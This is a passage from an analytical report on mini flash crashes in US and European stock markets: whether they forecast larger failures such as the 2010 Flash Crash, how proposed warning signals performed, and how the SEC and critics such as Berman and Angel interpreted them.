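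Different window lengths probably explain much of the disagreement over Nasdaq. Suppose high-frequency traders sell 3,000 shares in the first 1.5 seconds of a fall, then buy 5,000 over the next 8.5 seconds. A study with a 1.5-second window would conclude that they made the fall worse, while one with a ten-second window would find that they bought 2,000 shares on balance and softened it.

High-frequency traders in the E-mini behaved in roughly this way on ordinary days. Kirilenko and colleagues found that they tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, and continued for about four seconds after a price change. By the tenth second, they tended to do the opposite. Stocks may differ from futures, but this pattern makes both Nasdaq results more plausible.

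Interpreting the Paris figure requires knowing how often high-frequency traders start ordinary price falls. On the three days before the Flash Crash, such traders did 34% of the selling that traded directly against the best bid in the E-mini. Just before the bid dropped to a lower price, their share was 55%. Fast traders are thus often the first to sell ahead of ordinary declines. If they also start most small price falls in Paris, their 70% share of the crashes reflects their speed more than any special tendency to cause crashes.

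Kirilenko and colleagues also had data on the whole E-mini market, whereas Nasdaq's exchanges handled only about a third of the trading even in Nasdaq-listed stocks by late 2010. A firm that bought on Nasdaq while selling the same stock elsewhere would look like a supplier of liquidity in Nasdaq's data. Nasdaq supplied its own classification of high-frequency firms, while Kirilenko and colleagues inferred theirs from trading patterns.

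### What single-stock events leave out

The reversal that Brogaard and colleagues found matters most for comparing small crashes with large ones. When one stock drops, high-frequency traders have spare capacity and can often profit by buying. When many stocks fall together, they may reach their limits or need to sell some holdings to cover losses on others. The traders who softened the small falls might therefore add to a large one, so a long record of single-stock crashes that did little harm would be poor evidence that the market could cope with a joint fall.

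Single-stock events could therefore understate the larger danger, but this is an inference. News often moves several stocks together, and a trader who sells quickly on bad news demands liquidity without being under strain. Most of the moves in the study were also under half a percent, and high-frequency traders may behave differently when prices fall by 5% or 20%. The study's data end in 2009, before the Flash Crash.

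Berman's figures for 6 May support the same conclusion, since high-frequency firms sold more than they bought as the whole market fell and then traded much less. But the figures cover a single afternoon and don't show what the same firms would have done if only one stock had fallen.

Mini flash crashes that hit several stocks at once deserve more attention because, although rarer, they have more in common with the Flash Crash. A count of all mini flash crashes mostly measures how often a single stock's order book runs out of buyers. The simultaneous events that Braun and colleagues found would be good for testing whether high-frequency traders stop buying when several stocks crash together, but the database they used doesn't identify the traders.

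## Did small crashes become more frequent before larger failures?

Mini flash crashes were becoming less frequent when the Flash Crash occurred in May 2010. The daily average counted by Nanex fell from 33 in 2008 to about seven in 2010, excluding May. Anyone using the count to judge the risk of a larger failure would have concluded in the spring of 2010 that the risk was falling.

That counts against the claim that the small crashes forecast when a larger failure would come, but not against the claim that they exposed a weakness that could produce one. People who call the small crashes warnings may mean either.

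### Forecasts and demonstrated weaknesses

If small crashes forecast larger failures, a larger failure should become more likely in the days or weeks after small crashes increase. Testing this requires setting a threshold in advance, counting small crashes regularly, and checking whether large failures follow high counts more often than low ones. The test needs many large failures, but the five years covered by Nanex's list include only one market-wide flash crash. A warning signal that is on in a tenth of all months has a one-in-ten chance of being on before that crash by luck.

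A small crash can reveal a weakness in how the market works. A single trade at a penny proves that an exchange's software will match an order with a stub quote, even if it never happens again. Treating that weakness as a warning of a larger failure requires a known cause, a reason to think the same cause could do damage on a larger scale, and a check that nobody has since removed it. The number of cases matters much less, and even a conclusive case doesn't show when the larger failure would happen.

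### An alarm at 100 events a day

Mini flash crashes averaged about 127 a day in October 2008 and about 25 a day in May 2010. An alarm set to go off whenever the monthly average passed 100 would have gone off in October 2008, 19 months before the Flash Crash, but not in May 2010. Golub and colleagues write that they selected the months with the most events, so October 2008 was probably the only month on their list that would have triggered the alarm.

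A threshold of 24 would flag May 2010, along with September, October and November 2008. But Golub and his co-authors chose May 2010 partly because of the crash on 6 May, and the month's total includes that day, so passing the threshold that month doesn't count as a forecast of the crash.

Only three trading days in May 2010 came before the Flash Crash. Daily figures would show whether the count rose on those days or in late April, but Golub and colleagues published them only in a chart that squeezes five years into one panel with a logarithmic scale. The totals allow a rough estimate. If the other 19 trading days of May had seven events each, like the rest of 2010, 6 May would account for almost 360 of the month's 491. The true figure is probably lower, because prices stayed turbulent for weeks afterwards. An alarm set at 100 events a day may therefore have gone off on 6 May, but probably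 during the crash.

The totals also limit how high the daily rate could have been in April 2010. Nanex counted 1,327 events that year outside May. Even if all of them had happened in April, the month would have averaged 63 a day, half the rate of October 2008.

### False alarms and base rates

Later records show that other events can also cause a jump in mini flash crashes. Nanex's daily count passed 100 on the day of Knight Capital's computer fault in 2012 and again after Hurricane Sandy, but no market-wide crash followed either day. During the short squeeze of 28 January 2021, the 100 stocks that Henrichs and colleagues studied had 492 events, compared with an average of about four a day during the rest of that year.

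Small faults are common. In written testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the finance professor James Angel called minor problems at an exchange "routine occurrences". Exchanges regularly declare "self help", which lets them disregard another exchange that is malfunctioning, and traders work around the problem. He wrote that seemingly minor faults in data feeds spread through the whole network on 6 May 2010. If the same kind of fault is harmless on almost every other day, it is of very little use in predicting what will happen in the next hour.

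The rarity of large failures limits even a good alarm. The probability that a crash follows an alarm is

P(crash | alarm) = h × b ÷ (h × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the base rate of crashes, h is the share of crashes preceded by an alarm, and f is the share of months without a crash in which the alarm goes off. Nanex's list covers about 60 months with one market-wide flash crash, so b is roughly 1/60. Suppose h is 80% and f is 10% (both figures are invented). The probability of a crash after an alarm is then 12%, so about seven out of eight alarms are false. Such an alarm would still be useful, since a crash would be about seven times as likely after an alarm as in an average month. Nothing suggests that the count of mini flash crashes performs anywhere near this well.

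Small crashes help predict other small crashes. Henrichs and colleagues found that a day with several events was often followed by days with a similar number, probably because order books stay thin for a while. Gao and Mizrach found that the slower single-stock breakdowns they studied were predictable for up to two days. Breakdowns also became more likely when stocks across the market began to move together. Forecasting the Flash Crash would instead require predicting a market-wide failure from trouble in single stocks.

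Didier Sornette and Susanne von der Becke nevertheless thought small crashes might foretell large ones. In Foresight's *Crashes and high frequency trading* (2011), a review for the British government, they noted that mini flash crashes had not become more frequent, and doubted that such small moves were very informative. But they advised against dismissing them, because small earthquakes and epileptic seizures can be signs that larger ones are coming.

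The comparison with earthquakes suggests that if small and large crashes come from the same process, the number of small ones indicates how often large ones will happen in the long run, though not when. With the power law described earlier and an exponent of 3, falls of more than 8% should be a thousandth as common as falls of more than 0.8%. But this only estimates how often larger crashes will happen in single stocks. The Flash Crash required something that made hundreds of stocks fall together, and counting separate crashes doesn't measure how likely that is.

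### "Fractures" in bank stocks

Johnson and colleagues linked mini flash crashes to the 2008 financial crisis. The stocks with the most events were all financial, like the companies at the center of the crisis. The researchers compared the events to tiny cracks in an aircraft's fuselage, which can accompany or precede a break, and wrote that their finding "hints at a hidden relationship" between these fast "fractures" and the slow breaking of the financial system. They concluded that regulators can't assume that extreme behavior within a second is separate from extreme behavior over a year.

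Using different data, Braun and colleagues confirmed that mini flash crashes were concentrated in bank stocks and surged in September and October 2008. The order of events also gives the idea some initial support, since Nanex's count rose elevenfold in 2007, a year before Lehman Brothers failed.

The argument's weak point is its mechanism. Cracks weaken metal and bring it closer to breaking, but it is hard to see how mini flash crashes could do the same to a bank. Lehman failed because of its losses and because lenders would no longer fund it. A half-second dip of 1% in a bank's share price changes neither its loans nor its funding. Repeated jumps might in principle frighten lenders, but Johnson and colleagues offer no evidence that they did.

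It is much easier to explain how the financial crisis could have caused the surge in mini flash crashes than the reverse. When nobody knows what a bank's assets are worth, traders disagree about its share price, market makers quote fewer shares, and frightened investors place bigger orders. Braun and his co-authors link the surge to large market orders, which they say are more likely in a crisis. The timing also fits this explanation better, since the surge peaked in October 2008, the month after Lehman failed. If the events were signs of failing banks, as the fracture theory holds, most should have been falls, but rises were slightly more common in 2007 and 2008.

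A better test would compare banks that failed with banks that survived. If mini flash crashes warned of failure, they should have become more frequent in the shares of Lehman, Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual months before those firms collapsed, and increased less in the shares of surviving banks. Braun and colleagues' data don't allow this comparison because their sample includes only companies that traded throughout 2007 and 2008, which excludes all three. Morgan Stanley, which had by far the most events in their sample, survived.

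### Does volatility explain both?

Volatility is the obvious common cause. It rises in a crisis, so more price moves cross the fixed threshold for a small crash. Small crashes and large failures could therefore both become more frequent without either causing the other.

This can be checked roughly against the VIX, an index of the volatility that traders in stock options expect over the next month:

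| Month | Average VIX | Events per trading day |
|---|---|---|
| September 2008 | about 30 | 50 |
| October 2008 | about 61 | 127 |
| November 2008 | about 63 | 35 |
| May 2010 | about 32 | 25 |

The VIX doubled from September to October 2008, and the number of events rose too. In November the VIX stayed at October's level, but the number of events fell by almost three quarters. With an exponent of 3, doubling volatility should multiply the number of events by eight, to about 400 a day in both October and November. So volatility probably explains part of the surge, but this simple scaling doesn't match the counts.

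The VIX is an imperfect measure here because it reflects expectations for the whole index over a month, while these events depend on what happens in single order books within a second. The SEC's ban on short selling in financial stocks, from 19 September to 8 October, may also have added to the October figure. The ban kept some potential sellers out of those stocks' order books, which would make sudden rises easier. October did have many more rises than falls, but monthly totals can't confirm that the ban contributed.

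Even after adjusting for volatility, the frequency of mini flash crashes did not predict the Flash Crash. The VIX was about the same in September 2008 and May 2010, yet May 2010, when the Flash Crash happened, had half as many mini flash crashes.

*Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* supports the view that volatility is the more useful thing to watch. Systems approaching a tipping point often take longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. The study did not find this "critical slowing down" before financial crashes in three US and two European stock markets, but prices did become more variable before every crash. It concludes that the crashes came from stronger random shocks, not from a market so fragile that a small disturbance could cause a crash. The comparison with a cracked fuselage assumes that kind of growing fragility.

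Mini flash crashes offer a small test of the same idea, since each is a disturbance from which the price may or may not recover. Henrichs and colleagues found that the pattern of recovery was much the same in 2007–2008, 2014 and 2021, although volatility differed greatly. Over the first few trades, prices recovered faster in 2007–2008 than in the later years. This is the opposite of slowing down, but the study measured recovery in trades, not seconds, and only in single stocks.

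### Trades that trigger trades

Other researchers looked for early signals in the market as a whole. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, measured how many price changes were reactions to earlier price changes and not to news. The subtitle of their paper is "towards a prediction of flash crashes". They used a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely, as an earthquake does with its aftershocks:

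λ(t) = μ + Σ h(t − tᵢ)

News and other outside causes produce some price changes, and each change then raises the rate of further changes by an amount that fades with time. Adding up that amount over all future times gives the branching ratio n, the average number of changes that one change triggers directly. Those trigger others in turn, so one outside event leads on average to n + n² + n³ + …, or n ÷ (1 − n), further changes. This is about 0.4 if n is 0.3, 2.3 if n is 0.7, and 19 if n is 0.95. At n = 1 this average is infinite, so n seems to measure how close the market is to runaway price changes.

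Filimonov and Sornette fitted the model to 24 million price changes in the E-mini, in windows of 10 to 30 minutes. They found that n rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to more than 0.7 from 2007 on. Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013) write in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* that Filimonov and Sornette also reported precursors of the Flash Crash in the 10-minute windows.

Hardiman and his co-authors, who worked at an investment firm, found no long-term rise in the branching ratio. They let the influence of a past price change fade much more slowly than the earlier model did, and fitted their model to two months of data at a time. The ratio stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. To explain the discrepancy, they simulated markets in which the ratio was always exactly 1 but reactions became faster over the years. For these markets, the earlier method gave values below 1 that rose steadily,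 much like the published result. Its 30-minute window misses slow reactions, so it captures more reactions as trading speeds up, even when the total is unchanged.

If n is always about 1, it was about the same on the morning of 6 May as on any other morning, so it can't help forecast a crash. But Hardiman and colleagues agree that short-term reactions increased, and they reserved judgment on the claim about precursors. Short windows could still contain a warning signal even if the long-term trend is an artifact of the method.

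A later paper makes it easier to see what n measures. *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014) replaces the fitting procedure with a shortcut that needs only the mean and variance of the number of price changes per window:

n ≈ 1 − √(mean ÷ variance)

In 2010 the E-mini averaged about 350 price changes in ten minutes. If price changes were independent, the standard deviation of that count would be about 19 and the branching ratio, n, would be 0. A standard deviation of 62 gives an n of 0.7. The branching ratio therefore largely measures how much price changes bunch together, which depends on the length of the window.

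Bunching can also have outside causes. If news arrives in bursts, so do price changes, and a model with a constant μ will count many of them as reactions to one another. *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) notes that n equals the share of self-generated events when the outside rate is constant and n is below 1. As its title suggests, part of the dispute is whether an n near 1 comes from the market or from the calibration.

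### One-sided trading and diverging prices

A second proposed signal is VPIN, short for "volume-synchronized probability of informed trading". Its inventors, David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, reasoned that market makers lose money when the people trading with them know more than they do. Such trading tends to be one-sided, and if it continues, market makers will leave. To calculate VPIN, one divides trading into buckets of equal volume, estimates how much of each was buying and how much selling, and averages the imbalance over recent buckets:

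VPIN = average of |buys − sells| ÷ bucket size

A bucket of 10,000 contracts with 7,000 sales and 3,000 purchases has an imbalance of 0.4. The three economists reported that VPIN rose in the hours and days before the Flash Crash. If they were right, VPIN forecast the crash early enough for people to act.

Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014). They found that VPIN reached its record only after the crash and that it predicted short-term volatility poorly. What predictive power it had came mainly from a mechanical connection with trading intensity. Their objection resembles the one about mini flash crashes and volatility, that the new signal adds nothing to what simpler measures already show.

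Menkveld reports a third, more specific signal in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, a blog post about his research with Yueshen. The prices of the same asset on different exchanges drifted unusually far apart seconds before they collapsed. This happened in the E-mini and the largest fund that tracks the same index, as well as in the 31 stocks in the index that crashed most heavily. For example, the price of the manufacturer 3M on the BATS exchange departed from its price on other exchanges just before the fall. Menkveld detected the divergence with a standard tool from factory quality control, which raises an alert when a measurement leaves its normal range. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen suggests that a similar measure could perhaps warn investors three to ten minutes ahead.

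This signal has a plausible mechanism, since a seller who can reach only local buyers will move the price further. But the evidence comes from a single afternoon, and the signal's value depends on how often prices diverge without a crash. If divergences followed a bell curve, a stock would be more than three standard deviations from normal 0.27% of the time. A program that checked every second and used that threshold would produce about 63 false alerts per stock in a trading day, or almost 2,000 for 31 stocks. Requiring many stocks to diverge together would remove most of them. A few seconds' notice would still help only another program, such as one that pauses trading automatically.

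### What was visible before May 2010

The evidence that small crashes exposed a weakness in the market is stronger. By the end of 2008, thousands of them had shown that a stock could fall sharply on one exchange in under a second while other exchanges still had buyers, and that nothing would stop the fall. This weakness became a large part of the problem on 6 May 2010. Nomura's *Flash Crash Retrospective* (2011), a bank research note, points out that the stock market had no pause across all exchanges like the futures exchange's five-second pause. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in falling stocks, other exchanges did not, and prices there moved to absurd levels.

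A careful study of mini flash crashes in 2009 could have led someone to propose halting trading in a single stock on all exchanges at once. It would not have shown how a sale of futures could affect hundreds of stocks, or that many market makers would withdraw together. The Foresight review similarly distinguishes crashes caused by crowds trading in large volume from local crashes in thinly traded stocks, which it says are less contagious. No one did such a study in time, because Nanex found the crashes only afterwards.

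### BATS, Knight Capital and 24 August 2015

The forecast can hardly be tested on three later failures, because no one published a consistent daily count of mini flash crashes for the weeks before them. But the causes of these failures can be compared with what single-stock crashes had already revealed.

On 23 March 2012, BATS listed its own shares, and they lost almost all their value within 1.5 seconds. A software fault disrupted trading on BATS's own exchange in stocks whose tickers came early in the alphabet, including its own. Separately, as Golub and colleagues describe, a series of sweep orders on Nasdaq drove the price of BATS shares down through an almost empty order book. No earlier mini flash crash could have revealed the software fault. The collapse on Nasdaq was exceptionally large, but it followed a pattern that had appeared thousands of times before.

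Markets Media's *Loose Cannons*, a trade press article, presents the BATS offering and Facebook's troubled one as examples of a conflict between speed and reliability. It quotes a Mexican exchange executive who said that fast exchanges "need good brakes and proper seatbelts". Brakes would have helped with the fall on Nasdaq, but the fault at BATS called for better testing.

Knight Capital's failure on 1 August 2012 began with a mistake inside the firm, which had installed new trading software on only seven of its eight servers. When the market opened, customers' orders activated old code on the eighth server, which kept sending out more orders because it no longer registered that earlier ones had been filled. In about 45 minutes Knight made some four million trades in 154 stocks, and it lost more than $460 million. The failure caused the 299 mini flash crashes that Nanex counted that day.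 Earlier mini flash crashes could have shown that a burst of orders moves prices, but not that Knight had left old code on a server.

A small failure in oil futures did resemble the later one at Knight. The Foresight review describes how the trading firm Infinium switched on a new program on 3 February 2010, less than four minutes before floor trading in oil futures closed in New York. The program bought uncontrollably, sending 2,000 to 3,000 orders a second until it overwhelmed the firm's own system. Oil rose 1.3% and Infinium lost about $1 million. The firm blamed a flaw that kept the computer from recording its order properly, which is close to what went wrong at Knight two and a half years later. A list of mini flash crashes in stocks would not include this event because it took place in futures. It is still the most relevant precedent for Knight, mainly because it had a similar cause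 rather than because of its effect on the price.

On 24 August 2015, US stocks plunged at the opening after a steep fall in Chinese shares. The S&P 500 was down about 5% at its low, but a large exchange-traded fund that holds the same 500 stocks briefly traded 26% below its previous close. Many stocks on the New York Stock Exchange opened late, so market makers could not work out what the funds holding them were worth. Exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times that day, mostly in exchange-traded funds, and the pauses made it even harder to bring the funds' prices back in line with the value of their holdings.

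Small crashes had given clear evidence of part of this. Gao and Mizrach had already reported in the 2013 working version of their paper that exchange-traded funds broke down more often than other securities, and these funds had also accounted for most of the trades canceled on 6 May 2010. The difficulty of reopening hundreds of funds after a trading pause was new, because regulators had introduced the pauses in response to the Flash Crash. Mini flash crashes before 2010 could not have revealed this difficulty, but a single fund reopening at a bad price in 2013 or 2014 could have.

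## Why did regulators not treat them as warnings?

Nobody had counted mini flash crashes before May 2010, so nobody could have treated them as warnings. The SEC did receive warnings about fast trading in 2009 and early 2010, and the most specific was based on the collapse of a single stock. Once the small crashes were widely known, an SEC official argued that most were typing errors or reactions to news and had little in common with the crash of 6 May.

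### What the SEC could have seen

The SEC knew little about who was trading. Ted Kaufman, then a Democratic senator from Delaware, complained in *Unusual Market Activity*, an opinion piece on Vote Smart, that the records the agency collected from brokers omitted the time of each trade and the customer's identity. The SEC had proposed a rule to identify large traders in 1991 and again in 1994, but had never adopted it.

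These gaps would have hindered anyone trying to work out who caused a mini flash crash. Finding one took only prices and times, which were public. The New York Stock Exchange needed less than five weeks after the Flash Crash to produce a similar count. In a letter to the SEC, Kissane (2010), a lawyer for the exchange's parent company, listed how often stocks in the S&P 500 had moved sharply within five minutes on each day since January 2008:

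| Day | Moves of 5% or more | Moves of 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 18 September 2008 | 312 | 64 |
| 10 October 2008 | 1,133 | 132 |
| Average day, January to March 2010 | 1 | 0 |
| 30 April 2010 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 May 2010 | 13 | 1 |
| 6 May 2010 | 391 | 60 |

These moves are larger than most mini flash crashes and often slower, and the counts leave out trades that exchanges later canceled. Even so, 10 October 2008 had almost three times as many 5% moves as the day of the Flash Crash, and more than twice as many 10% moves. That day fell during a banking crisis, so few people would have looked for a fault in the trading system.

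On 5 May, the day before the Flash Crash, there were more 5% moves than on any earlier day in 2010, and 30 April came second. Only two other days since June 2009 had reached ten, so an alarm set at ten would have gone off on 5 May. But that threshold is easy to pick in hindsight, and the same alarm would have gone off on most days in the last quarter of 2008. Fear about European debt probably explains the moves before the crash, and that fear was evident without counting them.

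SEC officials thought the market had come through the crisis well. Brigagliano (2009), in *Testimony Concerning Dark Pools, Flash Orders, High Frequency Trading*, told senators that trading had stayed fair and orderly even in the fall of 2008, and that investors could expect to trade promptly at the prices on their screens. Nanex's list has 2,919 mini flash crashes in October 2008 alone, but he was right about nearly all trades. At 19 trades per event, the average in Golub and colleagues' sample, those crashes involved about 2,400 of the many millions of trades made each day, so someone who judged the market by its typical trade would hardly notice them.

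Brigagliano, then co-acting director of the SEC's trading division, also considered a network of linked exchanges safer than a single one, because trading moves elsewhere when one exchange has a fault. That is true when the fault is isolated, but on 6 May 2010 the links between markets also helped spread the fall in prices.

### Dendreon and five written warnings

On 28 April 2009, shares in Dendreon, a drug company, fell 69% in less than two minutes. The company was about to announce how well its prostate cancer treatment worked, and the price returned to its earlier level after the news came out. Some investors' stop-loss orders sold their shares at very low prices, and Nasdaq let the trades stand.

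Angel (2010), in *Examining the Efficiency, Stability, and Integrity of the U.S. Capital Markets*, reprints five written warnings that he gave the SEC over the following year:

| Date | Occasion | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May 2009 | SEC meeting on short selling | There will be more collapses like Dendreon's unless the market gets a "shock absorber" |
| 19 June 2009 | Letter on short selling | Most electronic exchanges abroad have automatic safeguards against extreme moves, but US exchanges have none |
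| 21 September 2009 | Letter on short selling | A faulty program at a large firm could start a chain reaction within milliseconds |
| Early 2010 | Study with two former SEC chief economists | The existing market-wide halts respond only to the Dow, and staff have to trigger them by hand |
| 30 April 2010 | Letter on market structure | A "big glitch" will come eventually, and the SEC will be blamed if it has done nothing |

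In the first warning, Angel listed possible causes of Dendreon's fall, including a typing mistake, a faulty program, a panicking seller, deliberate manipulation and a thin order book. He thought it was too early to choose between them, but argued that the market needed a safeguard whatever the cause. By the last letter, he was proposing an automatic halt for anything that fell 10% in a short time. He also cited a bungled order for a basket of stocks three days before that letter, which had forced the cancellation of trades in more than 80 of them.

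The Flash Crash came six days after that letter. Angel was partly wrong about the cause. He expected a malfunction or sabotage, but the program that sold futures on 6 May followed its instructions. His description better fits Knight Capital's failure in 2012. He was right, though, that nothing would stop a single stock from collapsing, and the remedy he proposed closely resembles the one that exchanges adopted that June.

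He also didn't need a count of small crashes to reach this conclusion, because one well-documented case, Dendreon, was enough to show the weakness. Dendreon's fall as a whole was too slow to meet the Nanex rule, and Kissane's table doesn't include it because the company was not in the S&P 500.

In the third warning, Angel also explained why exchanges had not installed the safeguard themselves. An exchange that halted a stock alone would lose business to competitors that kept trading it, so the SEC had to make all the exchanges act together.

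### A debate about fairness

The best-known request for action came from Senator Kaufman, who wrote to the SEC on 21 August 2009. According to *US Senator Asks SEC for Broad Review of Structure of Market Regulation* (Jim Hamilton's blog, 2009), he worried that high-frequency traders were taking advantage of small investors, that nobody was properly monitoring dark pools, and that differences in speed had made the best national quote a questionable measure of fair prices. These concerns about fairness supported a broad review, but they weren't warnings that prices might collapse.

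Schapiro answered that the SEC's "clear responsibility is to uphold the interests of long-term investors", as the financial news service Opalesque reported, and promised a review. In September the SEC proposed banning flash orders, which exchanges showed to selected traders for a fraction of a second before anyone else. In October it proposed new disclosure rules for dark pools, but neither proposal would have paused trading in a falling stock.

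In early 2010 the SEC asked for public comment on the overall structure of the stock market. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*, there was no "great sense of urgency" and the request prompted much less discussion than the SEC had hoped. The SEC asked, among other things, whether exchanges should have to respect the orders behind the best price on other exchanges. Rule 611 did not require this, and Golub and colleagues later blamed that gap for most mini flash crashes. Those who responded opposed closing it, as others had when the SEC wrote the rule.

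Several things made Angel's warnings easy to overlook. He gave three of the five in consultations on a different subject, short selling. An SEC employee had also told him a few years earlier that systemic risk was the Federal Reserve's job. And regulators were poorly equipped to check such claims. In a Financial Times article that Angel attached to his testimony, Schapiro admitted that their surveillance technology was often "as much as two decades behind" that of the firms they supervised. The article also reported that the futures regulator still received some of its data by fax.

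### Gregg Berman's case against the name

The circuit breakers that exchanges introduced in June 2010 made sudden moves in single stocks much more visible, because every halt produced a public notice. Journalists and academics began to describe these events as mini flash crashes and to cite them as proof of deep problems in the market. Berman (2011), in *Market Structure*, a speech to a conference of the securities industry, disagreed. His argument has five steps:

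1. To call an event a mini flash crash is to say that one stock suffered what the market suffered on 6 May.
2. On 6 May, market makers suddenly withdrew.
3. Sudden moves in single stocks generally have other causes.
4. The name is therefore "not only incorrect, but misleading".
5. The error matters because it harms investors' confidence and because a rule has to fit the cause of the problem.

His evidence for the third step came from notices by the exchanges and the industry's own regulator. Between June 2010 and May 2011, there were 43 trading halts in 29 stocks. From August 2010 on, another 61 price spikes caused no halt but led the exchanges to consider canceling trades. In 17 cases the move coincided with news about the company. In 16 of these, the news came from the media, the web or rumors, not from the company.

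Berman believed that typing errors, such as a wrong stock symbol or limit price, caused many of the other events. In some cases the public records showed one order far larger than the order book could absorb. In a few, someone had reported a trade at the wrong price, so the apparent crash never happened. None of the events seemed to come from market makers withdrawing.

He illustrated the fifth step with two examples. A halt gives market makers who have withdrawn time to assess the situation and return. But when somebody has mistyped a price, the market can usually correct itself within seconds, and a full halt does more harm than good.

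In June 2013 he went further, rejecting the "popular meme" that sudden price spikes show a broken market and may be signs of another crash like the one in 2010, according to Financial Advisor. Carrier Management reported that he blamed "sloppiness, combined with a lack of checks and balances". Someone might add a zero to an order, or a fund manager might accidentally ask for a large order to be filled immediately. He said that high-frequency trading had neither caused nor amplified the events the SEC had examined.

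### A hundred large moves and thousands of small ones

Berman linked 16% of the 104 events in his sample to news. He gave no breakdown of the other 87, and he introduced the claim about typing errors with "I believe". He published no list of cases, so his central finding is an informed official's judgment that others cannot reproduce.

Berman's sample also differs greatly from Nanex's list. Trading in a stock halted only if its price moved 10% within five minutes. His sample would therefore leave out a 2% drop in half a second, which Nanex would list, but include a 10% slide over four minutes after bad news, which Nanex would not. Surprising news and badly mistyped orders are likely to cause very large moves, so they are probably overrepresented among his cases.

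Berman's 104 events average about ten a month, whereas Nanex counted about 125 a month at the start of 2011. Even if Nanex had also counted all of Berman's events, he would have explained fewer than one in ten of the events on its list. In September 2012 the Senate Banking Committee heard testimony that mini flash crashes happened in single stocks almost every day. Berman's figures neither confirm nor refute that. They also start after the Flash Crash, so they can't show what caused the thousands of events in 2007 and 2008.

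Another study seems to support Berman but fits poorly with his figures. In January 2013 Ana Avramovic of the bank Credit Suisse classified the halts in single stocks since June 2010, leaving out very cheap and thinly traded ones. Financial Advisor reported her results:

| | Berman | Credit Suisse |
|---|---|---|
| Period | June 2010 to May 2011 | June 2010 to December 2012 |
| Events | 43 halts and 61 other spikes | About 350 halts |
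| News | 16% | 85% |
| Human error | "Many" of the rest | 9% |
| Bad prints (extreme quotes or reports) | "A few" | 6% |

The total of about 350 follows from the article's statement that 21 halts made up the last 6%. Both sources suggest that runaway programs were rarely to blame, but Berman gives human error as the main cause, while Credit Suisse gives news. Part of the difference comes from Berman's 61 spikes, which markets were reviewing because the trades looked like mistakes. But even if all 17 of his news cases were halts, news would explain only 40% of his 43 halts. Credit Suisse may have used a looser test for linking a halt to news.

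News can also be a poor explanation for a crash. In September 2008 a Florida newspaper's website published a six-year-old story about United Airlines' bankruptcy as if it were new, and the airline's shares temporarily fell more than 75%. Either classification could have counted this crash as news-driven. The false story explains why people sold, but not why the price fell so far before anyone checked the date.

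Cui and Gozluklu (2016), in *Intraday Rallies and Crashes*, examined 54 trading halts in large companies between June 2010 and March 2013, excluding those caused by official company announcements. The price falls reversed quickly. Sharp rises tended to last if there was news about the company that day, which suggests at least some of them were justified. Trading volume, volatility and spreads surged just before the halts. A wider spread could mean market makers had withdrawn, but a single large order also widens the spread by using up the best quotes, so this finding doesn't settle whether Berman was right.

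The same study found that while a stock was halted, volume and short-term volatility rose in stocks that traders often buy or sell together with it. The disturbance stayed limited, and the 54 events did not coincide with unusual volatility in the market as a whole. Still, a mistake in one stock can reach others through the same kind of trading that linked markets on 6 May.

### Were market makers really still there?

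It was also hard to verify in 2011 the claim that none of the events came from market makers withdrawing, because public notices and trade reports don't show canceled orders. Golub and colleagues found that the best quote vanished without a trade in 38% of the events they studied. The SEC couldn't examine this properly until January 2013, when it began using MIDAS, which records every order, change and cancellation on the public exchanges.

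Berman said in June 2013 that excessive cancellations did not seem to have triggered the events. This claim deserves more weight than the 2011 claim because it drew on MIDAS. But it covers only the events that SEC staff had examined, and cancellations can make a fall worse without triggering it.

Later French evidence casts doubt on Berman's statement that high-frequency trading had not amplified the crashes. *HFTs and Flash Events* (Laly, 2019) reports that in the 65 Paris crashes of 2013, high-frequency traders sold more as the crash deepened and kept selling during the recovery. Those crashes lasted 12 minutes and moved prices by 1.58% on average, so they differ from both Berman's sudden 10% moves and Nanex's mini flash crashes, but they show that his conclusion can't be extended to all crashes in single stocks.

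The first step of his argument has a different weakness. Nanex's rule has no condition about market makers, so an event can meet it whatever they do. Berman gave good reasons not to assume that a single-stock crash has the same cause as the Flash Crash. Those reasons defeat the claim that small crashes are smaller versions of the Flash Crash, but a typing error can still expose a weakness that matters in a larger failure.

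### Typing errors and a 99% fall

Sal Arnuk, a partner at the brokerage Themis Trading and a frequent critic of modern market structure, objected to Berman's 2013 speech. He accepted that a person may start the fall, but asked why a mistake should move the price of a large, heavily traded stock so far. He told Financial Advisor that the market "is set up to extract the most amount of pain from any mistake".

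Two recent cases supported his argument. On 17 May 2013, Anadarko Petroleum, an oil company worth about $45 billion, fell 99% in the last minute of trading. A week later two large electric utilities, American Electric Power and NextEra Energy, fell by more than half in the first minute of the day. Exchanges canceled most of the Anadarko trades. The New York Stock Exchange let the utility trades stand but called them "aberrant" and left them out of its record of the day's lowest prices.

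As with Progress Energy in 2010, a typing error could explain why these falls began but not how large they were. The size of a fall also depends on the depth of the order book and on whether anything stops it. The ban on stub quotes was already more than two years old, but it covered only market makers' quotes. Once a large order had used those up, it could still trade with anyone else's extremely low bid.

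In April 2013, shares in the software company Symantec fell 10% within seconds before a halt stopped the decline. The other three stocks fell at the very start or end of the day, periods that the automatic safeguards did not yet cover. Four stocks are weak evidence, and the orders may have differed in size, but the pattern supports Arnuk and suggests that the same sort of mistake can do far more damage when nothing interrupts the fall.

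People had pointed out this gap almost three years earlier. The first circuit breakers worked only from 9:45 a.m. to 3:35 p.m. In 2010, several commenters asked the exchanges to cover the rest of the day. Kissane replied that prices were normally more volatile at those times and that the markets had agreed to leave them out of the trial. Angel repeated the request to the Senate that December. Berman himself attributed the 61 spikes without a halt in his sample to stocks outside the program or to trading outside its hours. Laly also cites Golub and Keane's finding that most mini flash crashes occur at the beginning and end of the day.

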